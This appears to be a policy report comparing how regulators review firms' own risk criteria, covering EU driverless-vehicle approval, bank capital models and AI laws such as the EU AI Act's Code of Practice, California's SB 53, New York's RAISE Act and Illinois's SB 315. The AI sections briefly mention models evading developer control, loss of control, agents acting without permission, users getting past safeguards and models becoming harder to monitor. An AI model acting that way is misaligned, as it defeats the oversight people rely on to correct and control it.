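The EU's rules for driverless vehicles give the manufacturer unusually wide discretion. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods in a predefined area or between fixed points, and vehicles that park themselves. Before a manufacturer can sell such a vehicle, a national authority must grant *type approval*, which applies to every vehicle built to the approved design.

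The manufacturer must define the acceptance criteria for the risk that remains after it has designed the system. It must consider accident data, the performance of competent and careful human drivers, and the state of the art, where such information is available. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk.

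The law defines "unreasonable risk" as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. The statutory limit is therefore relative, with no fixed number. The manufacturer must meet it both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A robotaxi that halved total deaths would still fail if it were more dangerous than a human driver to cyclists at junctions.

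The Regulation also sets some specific requirements. For example, on urban and rural roads, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must cut its speed by at least 20 km/h before impact. The manufacturer's own criteria matter most in the rare situations that such requirements do not cover.

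#### Choosing the measure and the comparison

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), non-binding guidance published through the Commission's research centre, confirms that the manufacturer can choose the measure, the human service used for comparison and the threshold. The measure could be deaths, injuries, collisions or impact energy per hour, kilometre or trip. The manufacturer would normally compare a robotaxi with a taxi, and an automated shuttle with a bus.

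These choices could change the result considerably. A vehicle that drives slowly in a city centre covers few kilometres in an hour, so compared with a faster human-driven service, it could look safer per hour than per kilometre. The manufacturer has to justify its choice, but an authority with little data of its own may find that choice hard to challenge.

Ciuffo and colleagues also identify two weaknesses in the indicative figure of 10^-7. It is an average over the whole transport system, so it may not suit any particular vehicle or route. It also does not separate competent, careful drivers from the rest, and drivers in fatal accidents are not typical of careful ones. The guidance does not require manufacturers to compensate by choosing a more ambitious threshold or to tighten the criteria over time, but it suggests the first as an option and calls the second potentially good practice.

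#### Proving that a vehicle meets the figure

A manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of road driving without a death to be 95% confident that the death rate is below the indicative figure of 10^-7 per hour. This assumes that deaths occur independently at a constant rate λ, so the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT).

AutoReview's *Dit is de eerste in Europa geproduceerde zelfrijdende auto* quotes a plant manager as saying that Volkswagen's driverless van, the ID. Buzz AD, had completed more than a million test kilometres and should have its permits in 2027. At an assumed average of 25 km/h, a million kilometres takes 40,000 hours, which is less than 1/700 of the driving needed.

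Manufacturers therefore rely heavily on simulation. One method in the guidance simulates many versions of each scenario and weights the results by how often that scenario occurs in real traffic. Another replays recorded test drives with the current software to estimate how many collisions the vehicle would have had. Both can cover far more situations than road tests, but their results are only as accurate as the models of traffic and of the vehicle's sensors.

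A third method breaks the risk into parts that are easier to test. Suppose a camera misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and a radar misses one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both sensors will miss the same pedestrian once in 10 million encounters. But if heavy rain affects both, they will fail together much more often than that. The method depends on the manufacturer showing that such common causes are rare.

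#### What the authority checks

The approval authority inspects the manufacturer's validation plans and results and assesses whether the acceptance criteria are appropriate. It spot-checks whether the safety argument is logical and whether the manufacturer has implemented it. It also tests the vehicle on a track and in real traffic. The most sensitive technical analysis can stay at the manufacturer's premises, but the authority must be able to inspect it there.

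The manufacturer also needs a certificate for its safety management system, valid for up to three years. The authority must withdraw it if it finds major failings that the manufacturer does not immediately address. After approval, the manufacturer must report serious collisions without delay and send an annual report showing whether the vehicle is as safe in service as the original assessment predicted. Approval means that the authority considers the remaining risk acceptable for entry into service, but the manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the vehicle's life.

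This is a much fuller review than Norway gives an oil company's criteria. It still depends on the authority having enough expertise to recognise a weak comparison or an unrealistic simulation, and being willing to refuse approval to a manufacturer that has already invested heavily.

#### The 2026 amendment

The EU initially limited the effect of any mistakes by allowing manufacturers to register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year under its small-series scheme. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) was a step toward lifting this limit for automated valet parking, but it did not change the general rule on acceptance criteria.

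For valet parking, the approval authority now sets the pass/fail criteria for the tests. The vehicle may not exceed 30 km/h, and it must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. The EU gave the authority more control over the criteria when it allowed larger numbers of vehicles, although criteria are also much easier to write for parking than for city driving.

The manufacturer still chooses the safety distance and the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Several tests use an object of that size. If the manufacturer specified too large an object, a vehicle could pass those tests and still fail to detect a small child, unless the authority objected or required further tests.

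Other countries are moving towards similar rules. In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted a regulation on approving automated driving systems (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A related proposal for a global technical regulation would require a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after sale (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

### The three industries compared

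| Activity | Who sets the criteria | Who reviews them | Numerical? | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore oil, Norway | The company; Havtil fixes the figure for main safety functions | Havtil supervises, but section 9 requires no approval | The fixed figure is 1 in 10,000 a year for each load; section 9 gives none | A company can choose criteria that it already meets |
| Offshore oil, UK | The operator, within HSE's framework | The regulator must accept the safety case | Partly | The case can become paperwork |
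| Aircraft design | The aviation authority | The authority, with some work delegated to the manufacturer | Yes, 10^-9 per flight hour for each catastrophic failure | The manufacturer may class a failure as less severe than it is |
| Airline safety targets | The airline | The national authority oversees the system | Usually | Targets can be easy, and results depend on honest reporting |
| Airline fatigue limits | The authority, or the airline with its approval | The authority approves any replacement limits | Yes, in hours | The airline collects most of the evidence |
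| Automated driving, EU | The manufacturer, within a legal comparison with human driving | The approval authority, before sale | Optional; 10^-7 deaths per hour is indicative | The manufacturer chooses the measure and the comparison |

The driving rules are the closest working model for regulating AI more broadly, because an automated driving system is an AI system that nobody can test in every situation. A regulator could take a similar approach to an AI system with a narrow task, such as reading X-rays. The developer would write the acceptance criteria, and the regulator would check that the system makes no more harmful errors than radiologists doing the same work.

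This would be much harder for a general-purpose model. A driverless vehicle has an *operational design domain*, the set of roads, speeds and weather in which its manufacturer designed it to work, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent. For some of the worst potential harms, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, there is also no ordinary human service with an accident rate to compare against. If a law required the developer of such a model to define its own acceptance criteria but didn't require a comparison, the developer could choose almost any level of risk.

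## How do supervisors check the risk figures that banks calculate?

Banking law sets a limit on risk, and many large banks themselves calculate much of the risk that counts toward it. Supervisors have checked these calculations for decades, and researchers have compared them with what happened later. No other industry has such a full record of regulators reviewing firms' own risk figures.

The limit applies to *capital*, the money from shareholders and some long-term investors that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors lose anything. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes the rules. Like ICRP, it has no legal powers, and its members write its standards into their own law.

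### Four layers of capital

Banks must first meet a legal minimum for capital. A bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight and adds up the results to get its *risk-weighted assets*. Its total capital must be at least 8% of that sum. A €100 million loan with a weight of 50% counts as €50 million, so it requires €4 million of capital. The minimum also limits risk, because a bank's risk-weighted assets can be at most 12.5 times its capital.

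Next, the bank assesses for itself how much capital it needs. It has to consider risks that the minimum covers poorly, such as lending too much to one industry, and whether it would survive a severe recession.

The supervisor then reviews this assessment, along with the bank's management and controls, and can require more capital from that bank alone. If the assessment is poor, the supervisor can raise the requirement to a level it finds sufficient instead of rewriting the assessment. In the EU, it can also issue guidance, a further, non-binding amount that it expects the bank to hold. The law adds general capital buffers for bad times, and a bank that uses them faces automatic limits on dividends.

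Management also holds a buffer above the required capital, so that an ordinary bad year doesn't reduce the bank's capital to the level where the supervisor steps in. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of €100 billion. Its minimum capital is €8 billion, the supervisor requires another €2 billion, and the general buffers add €3 billion, for a total of €13 billion. If the board decides to hold €14.5 billion, its margin is €1.5 billion. If capital then falls to €13.5 billion, the bank breaks no rule, but its managers will have to explain the fall to the board.

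In its final principles, the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2013), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, distinguishes *risk capacity*, the most risk a firm could bear, from *risk appetite*, the amount it is willing to bear. Risk appetite is thus an internal constraint for the whole firm, and *risk limits* divide it among business lines. The *risk profile* is the risk the firm is actually running.

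In its consultation draft, the FSB said that a firm should put its risk appetite in writing for both normal and stressed conditions, and link it to its capital plans and staff pay. The link to pay matters because a trader whose bonus depends only on profit has little reason to stay within the risk appetite. The FSB also wanted qualitative statements for risks that are hard to measure, so that a firm couldn't leave out a risk just because it had no number for it.

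### When a bank's estimate sets its own minimum

Banks calculate risk weights for loans in two main ways. Under the *standardised approach*, the rules assign a weight to each broad type of loan. Under the *internal ratings-based approach*, the bank uses its own estimates, with the supervisor's approval, of the probability that a borrower will default and, for some loans, of how much the bank would lose.

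A bank can hold much less capital if it uses its own model to calculate risk weights. If the standard weight for a group of company loans is 100% and the bank's model gives 40%, the minimum capital for €1 billion of these loans falls from €80 million to €32 million. The legal minimum is still 8%, but the bank has calculated the amount that the 8% applies to.

Supervisors had good reasons to let banks calculate their own risk figures. Arnal and Lannoo (2026) explain in *Do Not Blame Basel* that a bank may be able to measure its risks more precisely than a simple rule can, and that the prospect of lower capital requirements encourages it to build good measurement systems. A uniform risk weight can also mislead, since it treats careful and careless lenders alike.

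Banks' models produced widely different estimates of risk. In a Basel Committee study from 2013 that Arnal and Lannoo describe, 32 international banking groups assessed the same government, bank and company borrowers. The differences in their estimates would have left the capital ratios of 22 banks within one percentage point of a 10% benchmark, but could have moved the outliers' ratios as much as two points above or below it. A later study found average risk weights for home loans ranging from 5% to 80%, though some of that spread reflected real differences between the loans.

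From 2016 to 2021, the European Central Bank reviewed banks' models in its largest supervisory project. It made more than 5,000 findings and raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models it reviewed. According to Arnal and Lannoo, material differences between banks persisted after the review. A regulator can therefore correct a great deal by examining models one at a time, but it needs a large expert staff and will still miss some problems.

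### Counting the bad days

Supervisors can test a bank's model of trading losses against actual results within a year. Each day the model estimates the *value at risk*, the loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. The bank counts how many times its actual loss exceeded this estimate over the last 250 trading days (about a year). These days are called *exceptions*, and an accurate model should have 2.5 on average.

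The number of exceptions determines the multiplier that the bank applies to its modelled risk when calculating its capital for trading losses. The first three columns below follow the current standard published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee. The last column is a calculation that assumes each day has an independent 1% chance of an exception.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance with an accurate model |
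|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | 89% |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 6.7% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 2.7% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 1.0% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 0.3% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.02% |

In the green zone, the supervisor generally adds nothing to the bank's capital requirement. A good model can land in the amber zone, which older rules called yellow, through bad luck, but a faulty model is the more likely explanation, so the supervisor raises the requirement. An accurate model would reach the red zone only about once in 4,000 years, so the supervisor presumes that a model in that zone is faulty. In 2026, EU banks were still using an older version of the trading rules, with multipliers from 3 to 4. Both versions raise the multiplier by a third between the green zone and the red.

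The current standard also requires separate tests of each trading desk. BIS lists two tests that a desk must pass every quarter to keep using the bank's own model. One is a backtest, and the other compares the profits and losses that the model implies with those the desk should have made.

Backtesting can miss a model that understates risk. If losses exceed the bank's figure on 2% of days, twice as often as the bank claims, the model will still fall in the green zone about 44% of the time. The test also counts exceptions without measuring their size, so a bank that loses slightly more than the predicted amount on four days gets the same result as one that loses ten times that amount on four days.

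### Evidence that banks understate risk

A lower risk estimate reduces the capital a bank must hold and makes its published capital ratio look better. Three groups of researchers tested whether banks respond to this incentive.

#### German loans

German banks began to adopt the model-based approach in 2007, moving their loans to it in stages. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this staggered introduction to compare loans under the two systems. Actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had predicted. Loans made under the model-based approach also had higher default and loss rates than the other loans, although their risk weights were lower.

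The financial crisis began soon after the change, and a model built on calmer years would have underpredicted defaults even if the bank was honest. But the crisis probably doesn't explain the whole result, because *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, which studied the same reform, found no such error in default estimates for loans that stayed under the traditional approach. The banks also charged more interest on model-based loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. Still, banks had some choice over which loans to move first, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not observe.

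#### American syndicated loans

In a syndicated loan, several banks lend to the same borrower, so their estimates of its chance of default should be similar. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) found that banks with less capital reported lower estimates for the same borrowers. The pattern held after the study controlled for lasting differences between banks, and it was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. A 2014 version of the study put the gap in default probability at up to one percentage point, which could raise the capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by as much as 33%, for example from 9% to 12%.

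This comparison shows that banks disagree, but not which of them is right. A bank might give a lower estimate because it knows the borrower better. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues found that banks with longer relationships with borrowers reported lower default probabilities on average, which is consistent with this explanation. However, Plosser and Santos found that low-capital banks' estimates explained loan prices less well than other banks' estimates did. If low-capital banks had better information, their estimates should explain prices better.

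Some evidence also suggests that banks do not generally understate defaults. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent*, compared nine large US banks and found that their default estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. Many more differed consistently in their estimates of losses after a default, which significantly affected their required capital.

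#### Trading risk

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, used backtest exceptions to test whether banks deliberately reported too little risk. They reasoned that a poor model could also produce too many exceptions, but that if the under-reporting was deliberate, exceptions should rise when a bank was short of capital and had more to gain from it.

Begley and colleagues found that a fall in a bank's equity led to substantially more exceptions in the next quarter, especially at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress. Their first draft (2014) reported three times as many exceptions after a fall of one standard deviation, but the abstract of the published paper does not include that figure.

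Models built in good faith also perform worst in times of stress. A bank that has just lost money in a turbulent market has less equity and a model fitted to quieter months, so it may have more exceptions even if its staff didn't mean to mislead anyone. To address this possibility, Begley and colleagues used a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly. The result supports their explanation, but no one can tell from exceptions what the bank's staff intended.

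No single one of these studies proves that banks deliberately understated their risk, but together they make it hard to believe that all the errors were accidental. The studies used different methods on different kinds of risk, and two of them found the lowest estimates at the banks that had the most to gain from low estimates. A supervisor should therefore be most suspicious of a firm's own figures when the firm is close to its limit.

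### A floor under the models

The Basel Committee's answer was the *output floor*, which it agreed in 2017. Banks with approved models may still use them, but their total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give:

Risk-weighted assets = the higher of (modelled total) and (72.5% × standardised total).

Arnal and Lannoo repeat an example from the Committee in which a bank's modelled total is 76 and its standardised total is 140. The floor is 72.5% of 140, or 101.5. This is higher than the modelled total, so the bank must use it. At a requirement of 8%, the bank needs capital of 8.12, which is more than the 6.08 it would need under its own model but less than the 11.2 it would need under the standardised approach.

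The floor works without anyone having to prove that a model is wrong. But a bank with unusually safe loans may have to hold more capital than it needs. Once the floor applies, the bank also gains nothing from a lower estimate, even a correct one, so it has less reason to improve its model.

By late 2026, most countries had adopted the floor in some form. Eurofi (2026), a European forum for financial policy, cites a Basel Committee assessment from October 2025 that described its uptake as nearly complete. The largest markets are at different stages:

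- **European Union.** The floor started at 50% in 2025, rose to 55% in 2026 and should reach 72.5% in 2030, with special treatment for some loans until at least 2032. At 55%, the floor for the bank in the example is 77, barely above its own figure of 76. Banks have lobbied to soften the rule. In July 2026 the European Commission promised proposals on the floor. It intends to publish a package of draft laws in the first quarter of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Commission Communication On The Competitiveness Of The Banking Sector*.
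- **United Kingdom.** The final rules came out in January 2026 and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Eurofi. Firms may keep their existing market-risk models for another year. The floor should reach its full level by 2030.
- **United States.** The largest banks have had to calculate their capital ratios twice, once with their own models and once with the standardised approach, and meet the stricter result. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* describes a March 2026 plan to replace this with a single, largely standardised calculation. In Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026), a Reuters report of 1 December, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision expected a final vote by the end of the year.

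The American plan removes most internal models, so it needs a floor less. But it keeps models for trading risk, where Arnal and Lannoo point out that the standardised figure could sometimes act as a cap. A bank could then use the lower of the two figures if its supervisor allowed it, which is the reverse of what the floor does.

The plan would also reduce capital requirements. *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) reports that Federal Reserve staff estimate a 4.8% cut in the main requirement for the largest banks. A regulator can therefore stop firms from calculating their own risk figures and still lower the amount of capital they must hold.

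### What an AI regulator could copy

Backtesting, which compares predicted losses with actual ones, is the hardest of these checks to apply to AI. If a bank estimates that it has a 1% chance per trading day of losing more than a given amount, it should see about 2.5 such losses in a year. If an AI developer estimated that its model had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, a regulator would have to wait 25,000 years to expect 2.5 catastrophes, and the test would require letting them happen.

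A developer could still test its forecasts of more common events. It could predict how often users will get past its model's safeguards, or how often an AI agent will act without permission, and a regulator could compare the predictions with the records. Repeated underestimates would be a good reason to distrust the developer's figures for rarer harms. Accurate forecasts would be weaker evidence for trusting those figures, because common failures may have different causes from catastrophic ones. Banks had a similar problem with rare events. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed an EU stress test in July 2011, months before governments had to rescue it.

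Comparing banks' risk estimates for the same syndicated loan doesn't require waiting for disasters. A regulator could similarly ask several developers or outside evaluators to assess the same AI model, then compare their estimates. As with the banks, a wide spread would show that the estimate depends heavily on who makes it, but not whose estimate is right. Developers would have to give rivals or outsiders enough access to assess the model, whereas banks in a syndicate already know the borrower.

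AI developers, like banks, probably have an incentive to understate risk. A low estimate could let a developer release a model sooner or with fewer safeguards, and developers that are short of money or falling behind their competitors would benefit most.

An output floor for AI would need a standard measure of risk to compare with the developer's own, and none exists. A regulator could instead apply the floor to safeguards. It might require certain security measures and outside tests for every model above a set level of capability. The developer could use a low estimate of its model's risk to justify lighter precautions, but not to go below that minimum.

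## What do AI laws fix, and what do they leave to the developer?

The main AI laws enacted by December 2026 set no numerical limit on the risk of catastrophe that a general-purpose model may pose. They ban some uses of AI, but mostly let developers of the most capable models set their own thresholds. The laws differ in whether a regulator can reject those thresholds and whether the developer must keep to them.

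### Uses that the EU bans

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a statutory limit in Article 5, which bans certain AI practices. For example, a company may not build a face-recognition database by scraping photos indiscriminately from the internet. An employer or school may not use AI to infer the emotions of workers or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. The first bans have applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

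Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that, from 2 December 2026, a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown.

Most of these bans concern a type of use, so the developer has no threshold to choose. A company selling software that reads pupils' emotions in class can't defend it by showing that it rarely makes mistakes. Some bans do depend on degree. The ban on manipulative techniques covers only systems that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm", and the Act sets no numerical threshold for that. The company has to judge first whether its system is covered, and an authority or court may disagree.

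### High-risk systems

The Act also regulates high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the developer, to eliminate risks through design as far as technically feasible and to control those it cannot eliminate. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall.

Article 9 contains no criterion for that judgement and doesn't name anyone to make it. In practice the provider makes it first, because the provider runs the risk management system. The provider must also define metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance and test the AI system against them.

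Manufacturers of medical devices work in much the same way. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of these devices, the manufacturer sets criteria for acceptable risk, compares each remaining risk with them and judges the overall risk. EU law on medical devices also requires the manufacturer to weigh the remaining risk against the benefit to patients, and for most devices above the lowest risk class, an outside body must review the manufacturer's evidence before sale. Article 9 of the AI Act does not mention benefits, and most providers of standalone high-risk systems assess their own compliance. The developer of a recruitment tool could therefore decide which error rate is acceptable and declare that its tool achieves it.

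Under Article 82, national authorities can later overrule the developer and require changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

None of these rules for high-risk systems applied in December 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until then, developers of such systems have to follow other laws, such as those on data protection and product safety, but not Article 9.

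### The most capable models

Article 55 sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which means a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, found the Act "relatively vague" on how to meet these duties. The Act also doesn't specify a level of risk at which the provider must stop.

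Most of the detail comes from a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that did not sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

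CSET says that signing the Code gives a company a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act. This probably overstates the benefit, because the Code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

#### How a developer sets its own tiers

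Commitment 4 of the safety chapter's ten commitments requires a signatory to specify *acceptance criteria* for systemic risk and use them to decide whether to go ahead with a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the text of the measures that implement this commitment.

Under Measure 1.1, the developer first writes a safety framework that describes and justifies the acceptance criteria and outlines the safeguards each level of risk would require. The framework also includes an estimate of when the developer's models will pass the highest risk level any of them has reached so far, and explains whether governments or other outsiders have a say in decisions to proceed. The developer must finalise the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market.

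Under Measure 4.1, the developer sets the criteria by defining *risk tiers* for each systemic risk, based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Tiers are required for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For any other risk, the developer can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

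These are capability thresholds, and the developer must explain why using them keeps the risk acceptable. It must estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, but it may give the estimate as a word such as "moderate". The Code does not require a numerical risk threshold like the one for aircraft failures.

The developer must also include a *safety margin* when it applies its criteria, though the margin's size only has to be "appropriate". Suppose the developer sets a tier at solving half of a collection of hacking tasks, and its model solves 41% of them. If the developer thinks better prompting could add 6 percentage points and improvements after release another 5, the model could reach 52%, so the developer should treat it as having reached the tier. The margin must also allow for safeguards that users might get around.

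This margin only allows for errors in judging a model against the developer's own criteria. Unlike Network Rail's margin, it isn't measured from a legal figure, because the Code has none.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, sell or use the model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. Where necessary, it must also hold back, restrict or recall the model. As with the companies' promises in Seoul, a developer whose model reaches a tier can still go ahead if it concludes that its safeguards are good enough.

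#### How much freedom the Code leaves

CSET points out that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but argues that fixing the criteria in advance at least prevents them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. Measure 1.3 weakens this protection by allowing a developer to update its framework. A developer could therefore loosen a tier shortly before a release, but it would have to record what it changed and why, and send the new version within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

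The framework must also remain "state-of-the-art". The AI Office can cite this requirement against a developer whose tiers are much looser than its competitors', but the requirement would be less useful if the whole industry had loose tiers.

The AI Office receives the full framework without redactions. Before release, it also gets a report on the model that explains why the risks are acceptable, details the safety margin and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Developers have to publish summaries only if a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and then only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

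### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million and adds that the Commission can restrict access to a model. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

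These powers mean the Commission does not have to accept the developer's judgement on thresholds. Under Article 93, it can require further safeguards if its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. So although the EU has no written ceiling on systemic risk, the Commission could in effect impose one on a particular model. Unlike an offshore operator in Britain, though, the developer can release its model without waiting for the regulator's approval.

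The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026, when the AI Office sent developers formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

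By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to the news site Rapporteur. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

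Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to enforce the Act in full. They wanted the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. This suggests that the Commission had not publicly taken those steps. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

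### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have written laws for *large frontier developers*. In California and New York, these are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Illinois uses the same two thresholds. All three require these companies to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

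#### California

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk".

The developer chooses how strict the thresholds are, and the clause doesn't expressly require it to stop when a model reaches one. The framework must cover how the developer applies safeguards after its assessments, and how it reviews those safeguards when deciding whether to deploy the model. A developer could satisfy those clauses with a framework that lets senior managers release a model after reviewing the evidence.

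The developer can also change its thresholds. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Suppose a framework requires outside experts to test the safeguards of a certain kind of model before release. A developer that skips the test breaks the law, which requires it to comply with its framework. If it removes the test from the framework first, and publishes the change and its reasons on time, it doesn't violate that requirement.

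Besides requiring developers to publish information, SB 53 bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how they follow their frameworks, unless the statement was in good faith and reasonable. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation.

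The public can read the whole framework except for parts redacted for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or cybersecurity. The developer must keep the redacted material for five years, but the section does not require it to send the state an unredacted copy. In the EU, the regulator gets the full document, and the public may get only a summary.

#### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The threshold clause in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) has nearly the same wording as California's, but it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles its thresholds. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) expressly allows penalties for a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". These penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million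 for each later one.

The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. These figures determine which risks the framework must cover, but they do not limit how likely such an incident may be, as a complete risk threshold would.

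Large developers also need a current disclosure statement on file before they can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement mainly covers the company's identity, owners, offices and contacts, although the requirement to file it resembles a licence. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will handle the statements. The office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks, but the Act gives it no express power to reject a threshold.

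The first version of the RAISE Act, enacted in December 2025, went further. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* summarises it as "prohibiting deployments that pose critical harm risks". It barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. This was a statutory limit, but it gave no figure for the likelihood of harm. The 2026 amendment replaced it before it took effect. Morrison Foerster notes that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

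California's SB 1047 would similarly have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Staff of a California State Assembly committee described its successor, SB 53, as much narrower and "very light-touch". Both legislatures passed a general limit on catastrophic risk, but neither limit took effect.

The ceilings would have been hard to apply because neither bill defined unreasonable risk by a comparison, the way the EU's rules on driverless vehicles do. A developer could not have known exactly how strict the limit was until a court interpreted it.

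#### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect in January 2027, but developers do not need a framework until January 2028. The National Law Review summarises the threshold clause as covering "processes for assessing whether a model poses a 'catastrophic risk'". Developers must comply with the frameworks they publish. The maximum penalties are the same as in New York.

From 2028, each large developer must also hire an independent third party to audit it every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* finds that this requirement has "no analog in California or New York law". The auditor needs expertise in the safety of frontier models, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

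According to the National Law Review, the auditor evaluates "substantial compliance" with the law and assesses the developer's internal controls. The audit could reveal whether a company ignored its own threshold, but a company could comply fully with a threshold that is too loose. Law firms' summaries differ on who sees the results. The National Law Review reports that the developer must publish a redacted audit report and submit it to the state within 30 days. Mondaq reports that the developer only has to publish a summary and give the state the report on request.

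#### Federal proposals and the White House Accord

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Under a July 2026 bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), licensed outside bodies would assess the "adequacy" of the largest developers' frameworks. This assessment would go beyond whether a developer has followed its framework, and it could include whether the thresholds are strict enough.

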